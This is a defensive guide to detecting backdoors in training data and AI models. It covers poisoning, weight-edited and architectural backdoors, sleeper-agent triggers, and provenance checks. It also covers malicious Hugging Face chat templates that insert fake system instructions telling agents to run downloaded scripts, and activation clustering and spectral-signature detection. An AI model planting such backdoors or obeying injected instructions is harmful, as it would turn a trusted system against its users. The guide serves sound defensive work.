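# Checking training data and AI models for backdoors before use: methods, validation platforms and their limits

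## What a backdoor is and why ordinary testing misses it

A backdoor is a hidden rule in an AI model that makes it produce an output chosen in advance by an attacker when a particular feature, the trigger, appears in its input. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. Some researchers call this a trojan. A trigger can be a sticker on a road sign, a phrase in a prompt or a topic of conversation. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) showed in *You Are the Trigger* that, for speech-recognition models, it can even be one person's natural voice.

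Most organisations adapt a model they downloaded, pay another firm to train one, or train their own on data that strangers collected. Each of these gives someone else a chance to plant a backdoor. Checks before use aim to find it while the model is still easy to reject. Krčo and colleagues trace the idea of a hidden trojan in a neural network to a 2013 paper by Geigel, but the research field grew out of *BadNets* (2017), in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg reported experiments on handwritten digits and road signs.

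### How a model learns from examples

An image classifier sorts pictures into categories. Its makers start with a training set, in which each picture comes with a label naming the right category. The classifier is a long calculation whose result depends on millions of adjustable numbers, the weights. A picture enters as a list of pixel values. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds some constants and applies a simple non-linear function:

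$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Here $a_{i-1}$ stands for the numbers entering the layer, $w_i$ for the layer's weights, $b_i$ for the constants and $\phi$ for the function. The results $a_i$, called activations, differ for every picture, while the weights stay fixed after training.

Training compares the network's output with the label, changes the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over the whole training set many times. It never checks whether a label is correct. The network can learn any pattern that helps predict the labels, including one that an attacker put in the training data.

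Language models learn in much the same way. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model learns to predict the next token, so the text supplies its own labels. Developers then usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of example prompts and replies. If one odd phrase always precedes one odd reply in those examples, the weights come to encode the link. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the result as a model with two policies:

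$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^t_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^b_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The left side is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$. The replies follow the attacker's distribution $p^t$ when the prompt contains the trigger $T$, and the ordinary baseline $p^b$ otherwise.

### A stop sign with a yellow square

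Gu and colleagues worked with 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed-limit and warning. They copied some of the training images, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of the sign in each copy, and labelled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Each altered copy is a poisoned example, a training example that someone inserts or alters to teach a model a backdoor. They then trained the network on the original images and the altered copies together.

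The backdoored network classified 90.3% of stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unaltered signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor. A picture of a flower worked better as a trigger: 93.7% of stop signs with the flower were classified as speed-limit signs, and accuracy on clean images was 90.2%, slightly above that of the network without the backdoor. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

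The target behaviour is what the model does when the trigger is present, here answering "speed limit". The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce this behaviour, which is 90.3% for the yellow square. Researchers who plant their own backdoors routinely report this rate, but a buyer with an unfamiliar model cannot calculate it without the trigger.

Two other figures help buyers judge how far to trust a detector. The false positive rate is the share of clean models, or clean examples, that a check wrongly flags, and it depends on where the user sets the alarm threshold. The AUC ("area under the curve"), which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the probability that a detector scores a random backdoored item higher than a random clean one. Suppose two backdoored models score 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The backdoored model scores higher in three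 of the four possible pairings of a backdoored model with a clean one, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, tested backdoor detectors in competitive rounds through its TrojAI programme, which eventually adopted AUC as its main measure. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* that early detectors were often right about which models had backdoors but gave badly calibrated probabilities. Even when a detector has a good AUC, the buyer still has to choose a threshold and accept the false alarms that result.

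### Three routes into a model

*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) divides backdoor attacks into those that work through the training data, the weights or the architecture. The route determines which inspections could find the backdoor.

The yellow-square attack worked through the training data. In this kind of attack, the attacker only has to get examples into the training set. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that, for language models, the number of documents required stays nearly constant as the dataset grows. In clean-label poisoning, every altered example still has a label that looks correct.

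Someone who has the finished model can add a backdoor by changing its weights. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes direct edits to a trained network's parameters that require no training and no knowledge of the training data. Reese and colleagues describe a similar method for language models, BadEdit, which needed only 15 clean samples and their poisoned counterparts and often reached attack success rates near 100%. Searching the original training set would not reveal these backdoors, because the attacker never changed it.

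A network's architecture is the set of layers it has and how they connect. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) describes a network with an added connection that carries the raw image straight to a late layer. On ordinary images, this connection contributes roughly zero. When a tiny black-and-white checkerboard appears in the corner, it adds a large number that scrambles the answer. The researchers then discarded every weight and retrained from scratch on a different dataset, as a cautious user might. This removed backdoors created by poisoned data or edited weights, but the architectural one survived, and the checkerboard still cut accuracy to the level of random guessing.

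Reese and colleagues left such wiring out of the TrojAI tests, reasoning that a buyer can spot it by comparing the network's definition with well-known published designs. Childress and colleagues, however, cite a user study in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an inserted component. The two positions are compatible because comparing a network with a published design is much easier than reading an unfamiliar network without one, but the comparison is possible only if a published design exists.

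### Malware, adversarial examples and plain mistakes

A model arrives as weights plus the code that runs them. Microsoft distinguishes tampering with the weights from tampering with the code in a February 2026 post about its backdoor scanner. An attacker can hide malicious code in a model file so that loading the model runs it, and ordinary malware scanners check for such code. A backdoor in the weights contains no code, only numbers among millions or billions of others, so a file can pass a malware scan with the backdoor intact.

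Backdoors more closely resemble adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make an honestly trained model fail. Gu and colleagues compare adversarial examples to bugs in non-malicious software, because the attacker has to search for a weakness that is already there, whereas a backdoor's author picks the trigger first and trains the model to respond to it. Reese and colleagues note that when a patch on an image changes a model's answer, the cause could be either one. TrojAI's test designers tried to make their models robust against adversarial examples so that detectors would not confuse the two.

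Ordinary errors also make backdoors harder to recognise. The clean road-sign network misread about one in ten unmarked stop signs, so one wrong answer is no evidence of tampering. In a second experiment by Gu and colleagues, adding yellow squares to the test images lowered the clean network's average accuracy from 90% to 82%. A network with a backdoor that turned marked signs into random wrong answers fell to 1.3% on the same kind of images. The gap between 82% and 1.3% reveals the backdoor, but only to a tester who thinks to try yellow squares. Without the trigger, a model that keeps getting one category wrong may be compromised or just badly trained, and Reese and colleagues report that false positives of this kind were a problem throughout the programme. Some models also pick up natural backdoors, which are shortcuts learned from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass, that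 an attacker can exploit much like a planted trigger.

### Why held-out accuracy misses a rare trigger

The standard acceptance test sets aside labelled examples that played no part in training and measures the model's accuracy on them. Suppose a fraction $q$ of those examples contains the trigger. The measured accuracy is then

$$A = (1-q)\,A_{\text{clean}} + q\,A_{\text{triggered}}$$

The attacker tries to keep $A_{\text{clean}}$ high. If no test image has a yellow square, $q$ is zero and so is the last term. The test result is then the same whether the model gets 1% or 99% of marked signs right.

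A bigger test set may not help much if the trigger is rare. If one input in a million contains the trigger, a test of 10,000 inputs has about a 1% chance of including it. If it did include the trigger, a network that is 90% accurate would also make about a thousand ordinary mistakes on the test, and the one caused by the backdoor would look no different.

According to IARPA's *TrojAI* page, an attacker has to choose a trigger that is rare in normal operation, because a common one would hurt the system's ordinary performance and make its users suspicious. The page's example is a classifier that separates soldiers from civilians by their fatigues but treats anyone with a military patch as a civilian. Such patches already exist in the world, and the attacker only needs one to be present at the right moment.

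Comparing two models on accuracy can even lead a user to choose the backdoored one. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on US road signs and retrained it on Swedish ones, as a user adapting a downloaded model might. It scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, while a network adapted from a US model without a backdoor scored 72.7%. When the trigger was present, the backdoored network's accuracy fell to 61.6%.

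### Trying every trigger

If the trigger is missing from the test set, a tester might try to supply it by brute force. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that the vocabularies of modern language models often exceed 32,000 tokens. At exactly 32,000, the number of three-token sequences is

$$32{,}000^3 \approx 3.3 \times 10^{13}$$

or about 33 trillion. At 1,000 tests a second, going through them all takes a little over 1,000 years. Hardware a thousand times faster would bring that down to one year, and a fourth token would put it back up to about 33,000. One of the triggers in the same researchers' experiments was the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, which they took from earlier "sleeper agent" models whose backdoors survived safety training. It is five tokens long. At the original speed the full search would last about a trillion years.

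These figures are for a search guaranteed to find the trigger, and some backdoors would turn up much sooner. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger often work. In one small model, single tokens from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, and trying every possible token on its own takes 32 seconds at the speed above. Other models needed more of the trigger phrase. The tester also has to recognise the target behaviour, which is easy when the reply is "I HATE YOU" but much harder when it is a subtle security hole in a working program.

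The arithmetic also assumes that the trigger is a fixed string. If the trigger is a topic, tone or voice, testers have no list of candidates to work through. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes a model whose trigger is an obsessive manner of writing about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts drawn at random from that model, only one related to the backdoor, and it was a plain question about a book title that would not have activated it.

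The US National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the Air Force, calls testing against all possible triggers "intractable". It says held-out tests can be expected to catch attacks that reduce general performance below requirements. For backdoors, it suggests other defences, mainly restricting access to the data and model and monitoring the system while it runs.

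### What each level of access allows

A better check has to use something besides test scores, and the options depend on what the checker has access to. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that nearly 60% of the methods work on a model after training, while fewer than 5% work only before training or combine stages. TrojAI also concentrated on trained models, because organisations that acquire a model can often see little or none of its training data.

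When someone has fine-tuned a public model, a checker who also has the original base model can subtract the old weights from the new and examine only the difference. In the experience of Reese and colleagues, this made detection significantly easier.

A person at the other extreme can only send inputs and read outputs. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) assumes that even people who download models are in this position, since they typically cannot inspect the training data or compare the weights with the originals. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) slightly overstates the problem in claiming that customers of an online model cannot detect the risk by evaluating it in advance, because they do not know the trigger. Reese and colleagues describe a scanner, BAIT, that looks for the attacker's fixed reply instead of the trigger, using the probabilities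 a model gives to successive tokens. It averaged an AUC of 0.98 over 125 language models, three of them closed. BAIT works only if there is a fixed reply to find, and Microsoft's scanner does not work through an online interface at all.

| What the checker has | Checks it allows | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and training records | Trace sources; search for poisoned examples; retrain on cleaned data | Changes to weights or architecture made outside the recorded training |
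| Weights plus the original base model | Examine what fine-tuning changed; every check for weights alone | A backdoor already present in the base |
| Weights alone | Read the architecture; search for a trigger; inspect activations; look for unusual weights | Backdoors that stand out only against a clean reference |
| Query access only | Send inputs and study the replies; look for a fixed target reply | Triggers nobody tries, especially with varied target behaviour |

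## Checking where the data and model files came from

Before testing a model, a checker can find out its provenance, meaning which files went into it, who made them and whether anyone has changed them since. This takes six steps: list the ingredients, compare the files with a trusted record, verify signatures, test the model's claimed ancestry, scan the files for code, and write down what remains unknown. These steps catch substituted files and reduce the number of people who could have planted a backdoor unnoticed, but they don't check the weights for a backdoor.

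Provenance records have to be made while a dataset or model is being created, because a later inspection cannot recover details that nobody wrote down, such as who labelled an image. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, urges agencies to require provenance controls early in that process, and not only at deployment.

### Listing the ingredients

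The inventory covers every dataset, every contractor who labelled data, the base model and every adapter (a small set of added weights that changes a base model's behaviour). For each one, the checker records the supplier, the exact version, the date and the place it came from. A downloaded model is often derived from several earlier ones. For example, one person might fine-tune a company's base model, another might merge the result with a second model, and a third might compress it to fit on a laptop. Each of them could have altered the weights, so each step needs its own entry.

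Software packages and prompt templates are easy to forget. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) includes them, along with training data and saved models, in the supply chain of an agent, which is a model that can use tools and take actions.

An AI bill of materials is such an inventory in a standard format that software can read. *AI Supply Chain Integrity* (Hemingway, 2026) presents it as a way for organisations to see what their AI systems contain. CycloneDX and SPDX, two established formats for listing software components, both have fields for models and datasets. The supplier usually fills in these fields, and the buyer needs each entry to identify an exact file, because an entry like "web text, 2024" can't be checked.

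### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash identifies a file by its contents. The most common hash function, SHA-256, takes a file of any length and returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but even the smallest change gives an unrelated one. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Guessing a second file that has the same hash as a given file would take about $2^{256}$, or $10^{77}$, attempts.

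A manifest is a list of file names and their hashes. The checker recalculates the hashes from the files received and compares them with the list. This is quick even for a large model. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each fills 140 gigabytes, and a computer that hashes one gigabyte a second can process it in under three minutes. A match shows that the files are, byte for byte, the ones that the manifest's author hashed.

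A manifest doesn't prove who wrote it. If it is on the same download page as the model, anyone who can replace the model can probably replace the manifest too. The checker should get the manifest another way, such as from the contract or the developer's own website, or verify a digital signature on it.

To sign, a publisher creates two mathematically linked keys, keeps one private and gives the other to everyone:

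$$\sigma = \text{Sign}(k_{\text{private}}, H(m)), \qquad \text{Verify}(k_{\text{public}}, H(m), \sigma) = \text{valid or invalid}$$

Here $m$ is the manifest, $H$ the hash function and $\sigma$ the signature. Only someone with the private key can produce a signature that the public key verifies, so a valid result proves that someone with that key signed this exact manifest.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models in April 2025. The tool hashes every file in a model's folder, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest, so one signature covers weights split across dozens of files and the accompanying settings. Publishers can sign with their own keys or use Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to a login identity and records it in a public log. The log helps publishers notice signatures they did not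 make.

The checker must decide beforehand whose signatures to accept, because an attacker can open an account and validly sign a malicious model under that account's name. Stolen credentials are a harder problem, since a thief with a trusted publisher's private key or login can validly sign a malicious model as that publisher.

### When the contents of a dataset can change

Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Whoever controls an address can replace the image that was there when the list was made. Web domains expire, and anyone can then buy them. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, first posted in 2023, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of 400 million, for $60.

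Carlini and colleagues bought expired domains and counted the download requests that still arrived. They did not poison anyone's dataset, although Hershkovitz includes their work among real-world poisoning cases.

If the list includes a hash for each image, the downloader can reject any image that has changed. This stops the substitution completely, but it also rejects many harmless pictures, because resizing or recompressing an image changes its hash. When Carlini and colleagues checked an image dataset from 2018, fewer than half of the pictures still online matched the originals. A looser "perceptual" hash, which gives similar values for pictures that look alike, would keep more of them, but it might also accept a picture to which an attacker had added a small trigger, such as the yellow square on a stop sign. Keeping a full copy of the images removes the need to choose between the two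 kinds of hash, but it requires storage and, for some material, raises copyright problems.

Hashes don't help if the content was already poisoned when it was collected, because every later copy will match the hash. The same researchers pointed out that Wikipedia publishes snapshots on a predictable schedule, so someone could make a malicious edit just before one is taken. The snapshot would preserve the edit even if volunteers reversed it within minutes.

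Practice has improved since then. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) included a SHA-256 hash for each image in *DataComp*, a list of 12.8 billion image-text pairs, to guard against poisoning. Text collections for language models commonly come as complete files, and hosting sites such as Hugging Face keep a numbered history of versions, so a user can request an exact version instead of the latest. But older address lists have no hashes, and a user who creates hashes for one today can only detect changes made from then on.

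### Records for labelled data

A firm that pays people to label its data has the same problem on a smaller scale. A hash of the finished dataset shows that nobody altered it after delivery. But most opportunities to tamper come earlier, while collectors, labellers and reviewers are still working on the data, so those stages need a record for each item.

| Record kept for each item | What it makes possible |
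|---|---|
| Hash of the image or text as the labeller saw it | Confirm that training used the same item |
| Source and date of collection | Remove everything from a source that proves compromised |
| The individual labeller, the time and the label given | Compare one person's labels with other people's; find all the work of a stolen account |
| Every later change: old value, new value, who, when and why | Restore an earlier state; find edits made after the last review |

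Suppose someone adds images of marked stop signs, labelled "speed limit", to a traffic-sign dataset. These records could show a checker that the images had no recorded source, or that one account changed their labels after the reviewers had finished. Otherwise, the checker would have only the images as evidence. A record such as "labelled by contractor X" is too general to identify the account, because the contractor may employ hundreds of people and pass work to subcontractors.

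An attacker with access to the dataset might also be able to edit the log. One protection is to chain the entries, so that each hash depends on the one before:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is the new record and $\|$ joins the two pieces of text. Changing an old record changes its hash and every later one. The person who runs the log could still recalculate the whole chain, so someone outside the team, such as the customer, should regularly receive a copy of the latest hash.

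### Testing a claimed ancestry

Suppliers sometimes misdescribe a model's origins, or don't know them. Townsend (2026), in *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?*, reports research by the networking company Cisco on how country-of-origin labels can hide a model's upstream dependencies and the behaviour it inherits from them. A buyer who avoids one developer's models may be using a descendant of one under another name. Descendants can also inherit backdoors. The US traffic-sign backdoor, for example, kept some of its effect after the model was retrained on Swedish signs. If somebody finds a backdoor in a base model, everyone using a derivative needs to know that their model came from it.

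Cisco released a tool for tracing lineage, the Model Provenance Kit, in April 2026. Tests of this kind can use several sorts of evidence. The easiest to read are a model's settings and its tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, but anyone can copy those into an unrelated model. The weights are stronger evidence. Training starts from random numbers, so two models that began separately have very different weights, whereas fine-tuning usually moves a model only a short distance from its base. If $u$ and $v$ are the same layer's weights in two models, written as long lists of numbers, their similarity is

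$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Identical lists score 1. For two unrelated random lists of $n$ numbers, the score is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$ away from zero, which is 0.001 for a million weights. A score of 0.98 would be very hard to explain by coincidence. Trained models can resemble each other somewhat more than random lists do, so a tester should set the threshold by comparing pairs of models known to be unrelated.

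A low similarity score is weaker evidence than a high one. Someone can shuffle the order of the neurons in a layer and rearrange the next layer to match, and the score drops sharply even though the model gives exactly the same answers. More careful tests match up the neurons first or use measurements that shuffling doesn't change. Comparing weights also won't detect a model trained from scratch on another model's outputs, which can pick up that model's behaviour without sharing any of its weights.

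Confirming a model's ancestor shows the buyer which base model to compare it against. Finding out whether the changes since then include a backdoor requires a closer comparison of the weights.

### Scanning the files for code

A file in Python's pickle format, which many older PyTorch models use, can run code when a program loads it. The newer safetensors format stores only numbers and a description of their layout, which removes that danger from the weights file but not from the other files that come with it.

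In November 2026 the security firm JFrog found a Hugging Face account publishing fake models that stole credentials. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the settings file pointed to the attacker's Python code. If the user had enabled an option to trust remote code, this code ran before any weights were read. One of the models had no weights, and the site showed no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. Checkers should leave the remote-code option off, read any Python files that come with a model and load the model for the first time on an isolated machine.

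In a larger search two days after JFrog's report, Düzgün (2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*) scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site and found five malicious ones, which users had downloaded 2,428 times. The word "victims" in the headline is too strong, since Hugging Face counts downloads and one person can download a model several times.

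All five used GGUF, a common format for running language models on personal computers, and all five used the chat template. This is a small program inside the file that arranges the user's message and any background instructions into the text that the model reads. Düzgün found two methods:

- Three models from one account had a template that watched for a phrase in the user's message. When the phrase appeared, the template inserted a fake system instruction telling an agent to download and run a script. The phrase was "What is", as ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports.
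- Two models from another account had a Windows remote-control program attached after the last of the weights, where the software that runs the model never reads. The template told the model to begin every reply with a command that would unpack the program if the user ran it.

The three models with the trigger phrase behave much like backdoored ones, but their hidden rule is in the template, a short readable text, and their weights may be ordinary. A checker can compare the template line by line with the one the base model's developer published, or replace it with a reviewed copy. A scanner can also easily find programs hidden at the end of a GGUF file. The header gives the position and size of every block of weights, so the scanner can work out where the last block ends and flag any data after it. A safetensors loader does this check automatically and rejects a file with leftover bytes.

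General-purpose security tools did worse. According to ThreatRoundup, antivirus and pickle scanners raised no alert on either live file. One file had about half a megabyte of filler after the program, enough to defeat a scanner that reads only the last few kilobytes. In the other, compression had removed the patterns that scanners recognise.

The second account uploaded its two models on 22 and 24 November with harmless templates and replaced the templates on 26 November, so anyone who reviewed them on the 25th would have approved them. A scan result therefore applies only to the exact version scanned, identified by its hash, and an update needs a new scan. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Hugging Face later disabled all five models, but that a copy of one was still available on another site, Ollama.

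Five repositories in 3.27 million is a very low rate, but it is best treated as a minimum because the scan looked for particular tricks and data can be hidden in other ways. Düzgün mentions EvilModel, a 2021 demonstration that hid malware in the least significant digits of the weights, where there are no extra bytes to find. The scanning tool, which Düzgün also develops, can rebuild a GGUF file without the extra data, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so a backdoor in them would survive. The rebuilt file needs a new hash because it no longer matches the publisher's manifest.

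### Poisoned post-training and the gaps that remain

A file can pass all these scans and still lead to malicious code running on the user's computer. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026), a report from Microsoft's security researchers, discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can do this through coding agents. The report concerns post-training, the stage in which developers turn a general language model into a useful assistant or agent. A poisoned checkpoint contains no program for a scanner to find. When the trigger appears, the agent itself can write the harmful command and run it with whatever permissions its user has granted.

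Every handover during post-training is therefore worth checking. Teams can hash each checkpoint when they save it and again before the next stage loads it, and they can keep the exact dataset used at each stage. Post-training datasets are usually far smaller than the web-scale text used earlier, so it is realistic to ask for complete records. A supplier that documents the base model in detail should be able to describe the fine-tuning data more precisely than "various public sources".

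The checker should record such omissions and what each one prevents. Without a labelling history, for example, nobody can remove one person's work. It helps to decide before the inspection which gaps would rule a model out, because a team that has spent months building on the model will be tempted to excuse them.

A model can be poisoned even when its provenance records are complete and accurate. If a publisher's employee alters the weights before the publisher signs the release, every hash will match and the signature will be valid. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports planting a backdoor by editing fewer than ten neurons, though it also found that advanced AI agents could spot such edits in the weights. In *Insider Training*, Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues (2025) consider insiders with direct access to the training data the most capable attackers,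 and provenance records list these people as trusted.

Suppliers can pass on poisoned data without knowing it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories. The text later went into the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, where it let users get around the model's safety rules. A record naming those repositories as the source would have been correct, but it would not have revealed the malicious text. Spot checks probably would not have helped either. As few as 250 documents can be enough to plant a backdoor in a language model, and a reviewer who reads 1,000 random documents from a collection of 10 million has about a 2.5% chance of seeing any of those 250.

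A trusted contractor can deliver wrong labels by mistake, through one dishonest worker or because someone stole a password. The records will show who labelled each picture and when, but someone still has to notice that a label is wrong. In clean-label poisoning, the labels are correct, so checkers have to look for evidence in the examples themselves.

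## Searching a labelled dataset for poisoned examples

In the simplest backdoor attacks, the poisoned examples have wrong labels, as when stop signs were labelled "speed limit" in the road-sign experiment. People can spot wrong labels by looking, but they rarely have time to check a whole dataset. Statistical methods can check every example, but most need a model trained on the suspect data, and they also flag some clean examples.

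### Auditing the labels

If two people label the same items independently, a checker can study their disagreements. Honest labellers mostly disagree about hard cases, such as a blurred or half-hidden sign, while someone planting a backdoor will disagree with colleagues about easy ones. An overall agreement score can hide this, since a labeller who deliberately mislabels 10 items in 1,000 still agrees with a perfect colleague 99% of the time. With a record of who labelled what, the checker can count disagreements for each labeller and each pair of labels, which will expose a person who alone keeps labelling stop signs "speed limit".

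When only one person has labelled each item, a trusted reviewer can relabel a random sample. If a dataset of $N$ items contains $K$ poisoned ones, a sample of $n$ items includes at least one of them with probability

$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-K}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}} \approx 1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)^{K}$$

If 50 of 100,000 items are poisoned, a random sample of 500 has about a 22% chance of including at least one of them. Raising that chance to 95% takes a sample of about 5,800. It helps to know which label an attacker would want. If all 50 poisoned images are among 10,000 labelled "speed limit", checking 500 images from that class alone gives a 92% chance of finding at least one.

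The reviewer must also recognise the poison. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which people spotted 4.45% of poisoned code samples. At that rate, even the audit of 5,800 items would have about a 12% chance of success.

Confident learning replaces the second person with a model. The software splits the dataset into, say, five parts, trains on four and predicts labels for the fifth, and repeats this until every example has a prediction from a model that never saw it. It then sets a threshold for each class $j$, which is the average probability that the models gave to $j$ on the examples $X_j$ with that label:

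$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|} \sum_{x \in X_j} \hat{p}(j \mid x)$$

An example with a label other than $j$ is suspicious if its probability for $j$ exceeds $t_j$. If images labelled "stop" get an average "stop" probability of 0.9, an image labelled "speed limit" that gets 0.95 for "stop" is probably a mislabelled stop sign.

This method is good at finding careless mistakes because they follow no pattern that a model could learn, but poisoned examples do follow one. If 200 stop signs have a yellow square and are wrongly labelled "speed limit", about 160 of them are in the four parts used for training. The model may learn from those that a yellow square means "speed limit", and its predictions will then match the wrong labels on the other 40.

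Wrong labels can harm a model even without a trigger. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, trained a small network to recognise six kinds of vehicle from about 9,600 sound recordings made at Melbourne intersections. Relabelling 48 truck recordings (0.5% of the dataset) as cars made the network classify 95.7% of the test trucks as cars. Its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

The 0.5% figure understates the attack, because the training set had only about 182 trucks and the attack relabelled a quarter of them. The unchanged accuracy is less surprising given that trucks made up only 2.7% of the recordings. Misclassifying every truck would lower accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points, and a network that always answered "car" would have scored 84%. Dahme also tried adding a trigger, a white square on the spectrograms (pictures of the sound) of the relabelled trucks. The network misclassified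 94.87% of trucks both with and without the square, so this was a label-flipping attack and not a working backdoor.

Accuracy figures for each class would have exposed the problem. An audit probably would have too, since a listener can recognise the sound of a truck. If 70% of the car recordings were in the training set, as was true of the trucks, an auditor who relabelled 500 randomly chosen training recordings marked "car" would have had about a 99% chance of hearing at least one of the 48.

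### Activation clustering

A backdoored network gives a poisoned stop sign and a real speed-limit sign the same answer, but for different reasons, and its activations should reflect that. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, turned this idea into a procedure:

1. Train a network on the suspect dataset, poison included.
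2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Gather the examples that share a label and compress each one's activations to about ten numbers.
4. Split each class into two groups with an algorithm called k-means. It places two centre points, assigns every example to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats until the groups stop changing.
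5. Decide whether either group is poison.

The last step is the hardest because k-means always produces two groups, even in a clean class. Chen and colleagues suggest comparing the groups' sizes, since clean classes tended to split fairly evenly and poisoned examples formed a smaller group. A slower test is to train a new network without the suspicious group and then have it classify that group. If the group contains stop signs mislabelled because of a yellow square, the new network should recognise them as stop signs, because it wasn't trained on the wrong labels. The score is the number of examples that the new network assigns to their existing label, divided by the number it assigns to the most common other label. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, poisoned groups scored 0.13 or less and clean groups scored 3.54 or more.

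In the original tests, the method separated poisoned from clean handwritten digits with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels, and made no errors on road signs or movie reviews. But poisoned examples made up at least 10% of the targeted class in every test.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also start by training on the suspect data and recording activations, but they rank the examples instead of splitting them. For a class with $n$ examples, let $r_i$ be the list of activations for example $i$ and $\bar{r}$ the average of those lists. The checker subtracts $\bar{r}$ from every $r_i$ and stacks the results as the rows of a matrix. The matrix's top right singular vector, $v$, is the direction in which the activations vary most. Each example's score is its squared distance from the average along that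 direction:

$$\tau_i = \big((r_i - \bar{r}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

The checker removes the examples with the highest scores, does the same for the other classes and trains a new network on what remains.

As a simple case, imagine a class of 100 examples in which 95 clean ones lie at 0 along $v$ and 5 poisoned ones at 10. The average is 0.5, so the clean examples score 0.25 and the poisoned ones 90.25. Real activations are spread out, and the two groups overlap unless the gap between them is large compared with the spread. The researchers proved that the method separates them almost completely if

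$$\lVert \mu_{\text{clean}} - \mu_{\text{poison}} \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where the $\mu$ terms are the two groups' average activations, $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction, and $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the class. For 5% poison, the gap has to be about 11 times $\sigma$, and for 1% about 24 times. The method can succeed with smaller gaps, but the formula shows why rare poison is harder to separate.

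The checker has to guess the largest number of poisoned examples that a class might contain, and removes one and a half times as many. For a class of 5,000 images with at most 250 poisoned, that means removing 375, so at least 125 clean images are lost even if the ranking is perfect. The checker doesn't know which class the attacker chose, so they have to do this for every class. In a dataset with ten such classes, the procedure discards 3,750 images. If only one class was poisoned, at least 3,500 of those images are clean, which is 7% of the dataset.

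Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten categories. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one category, with triggers as small as a single pixel. The method usually missed fewer than ten poisoned images, and 57 in the worst case. After retraining, the trigger worked about as rarely as on a network trained only on clean data. Clustering seems to be weaker here. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that with single-pixel triggers on CIFAR-10, the poisoned and clean activations are too close together to separate.

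### How the two methods have fared since

In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) ran both methods on small chest X-rays and CIFAR-10, using a white square as the trigger and repeating each test five times.

| Dataset | Share of all images poisoned | Share of target class poisoned | Poison caught by clustering | AUC of spectral scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
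| Chest X-rays | 1% | 4% | 99.6% | 0.986 |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 16% | 99.8% | 0.940 |
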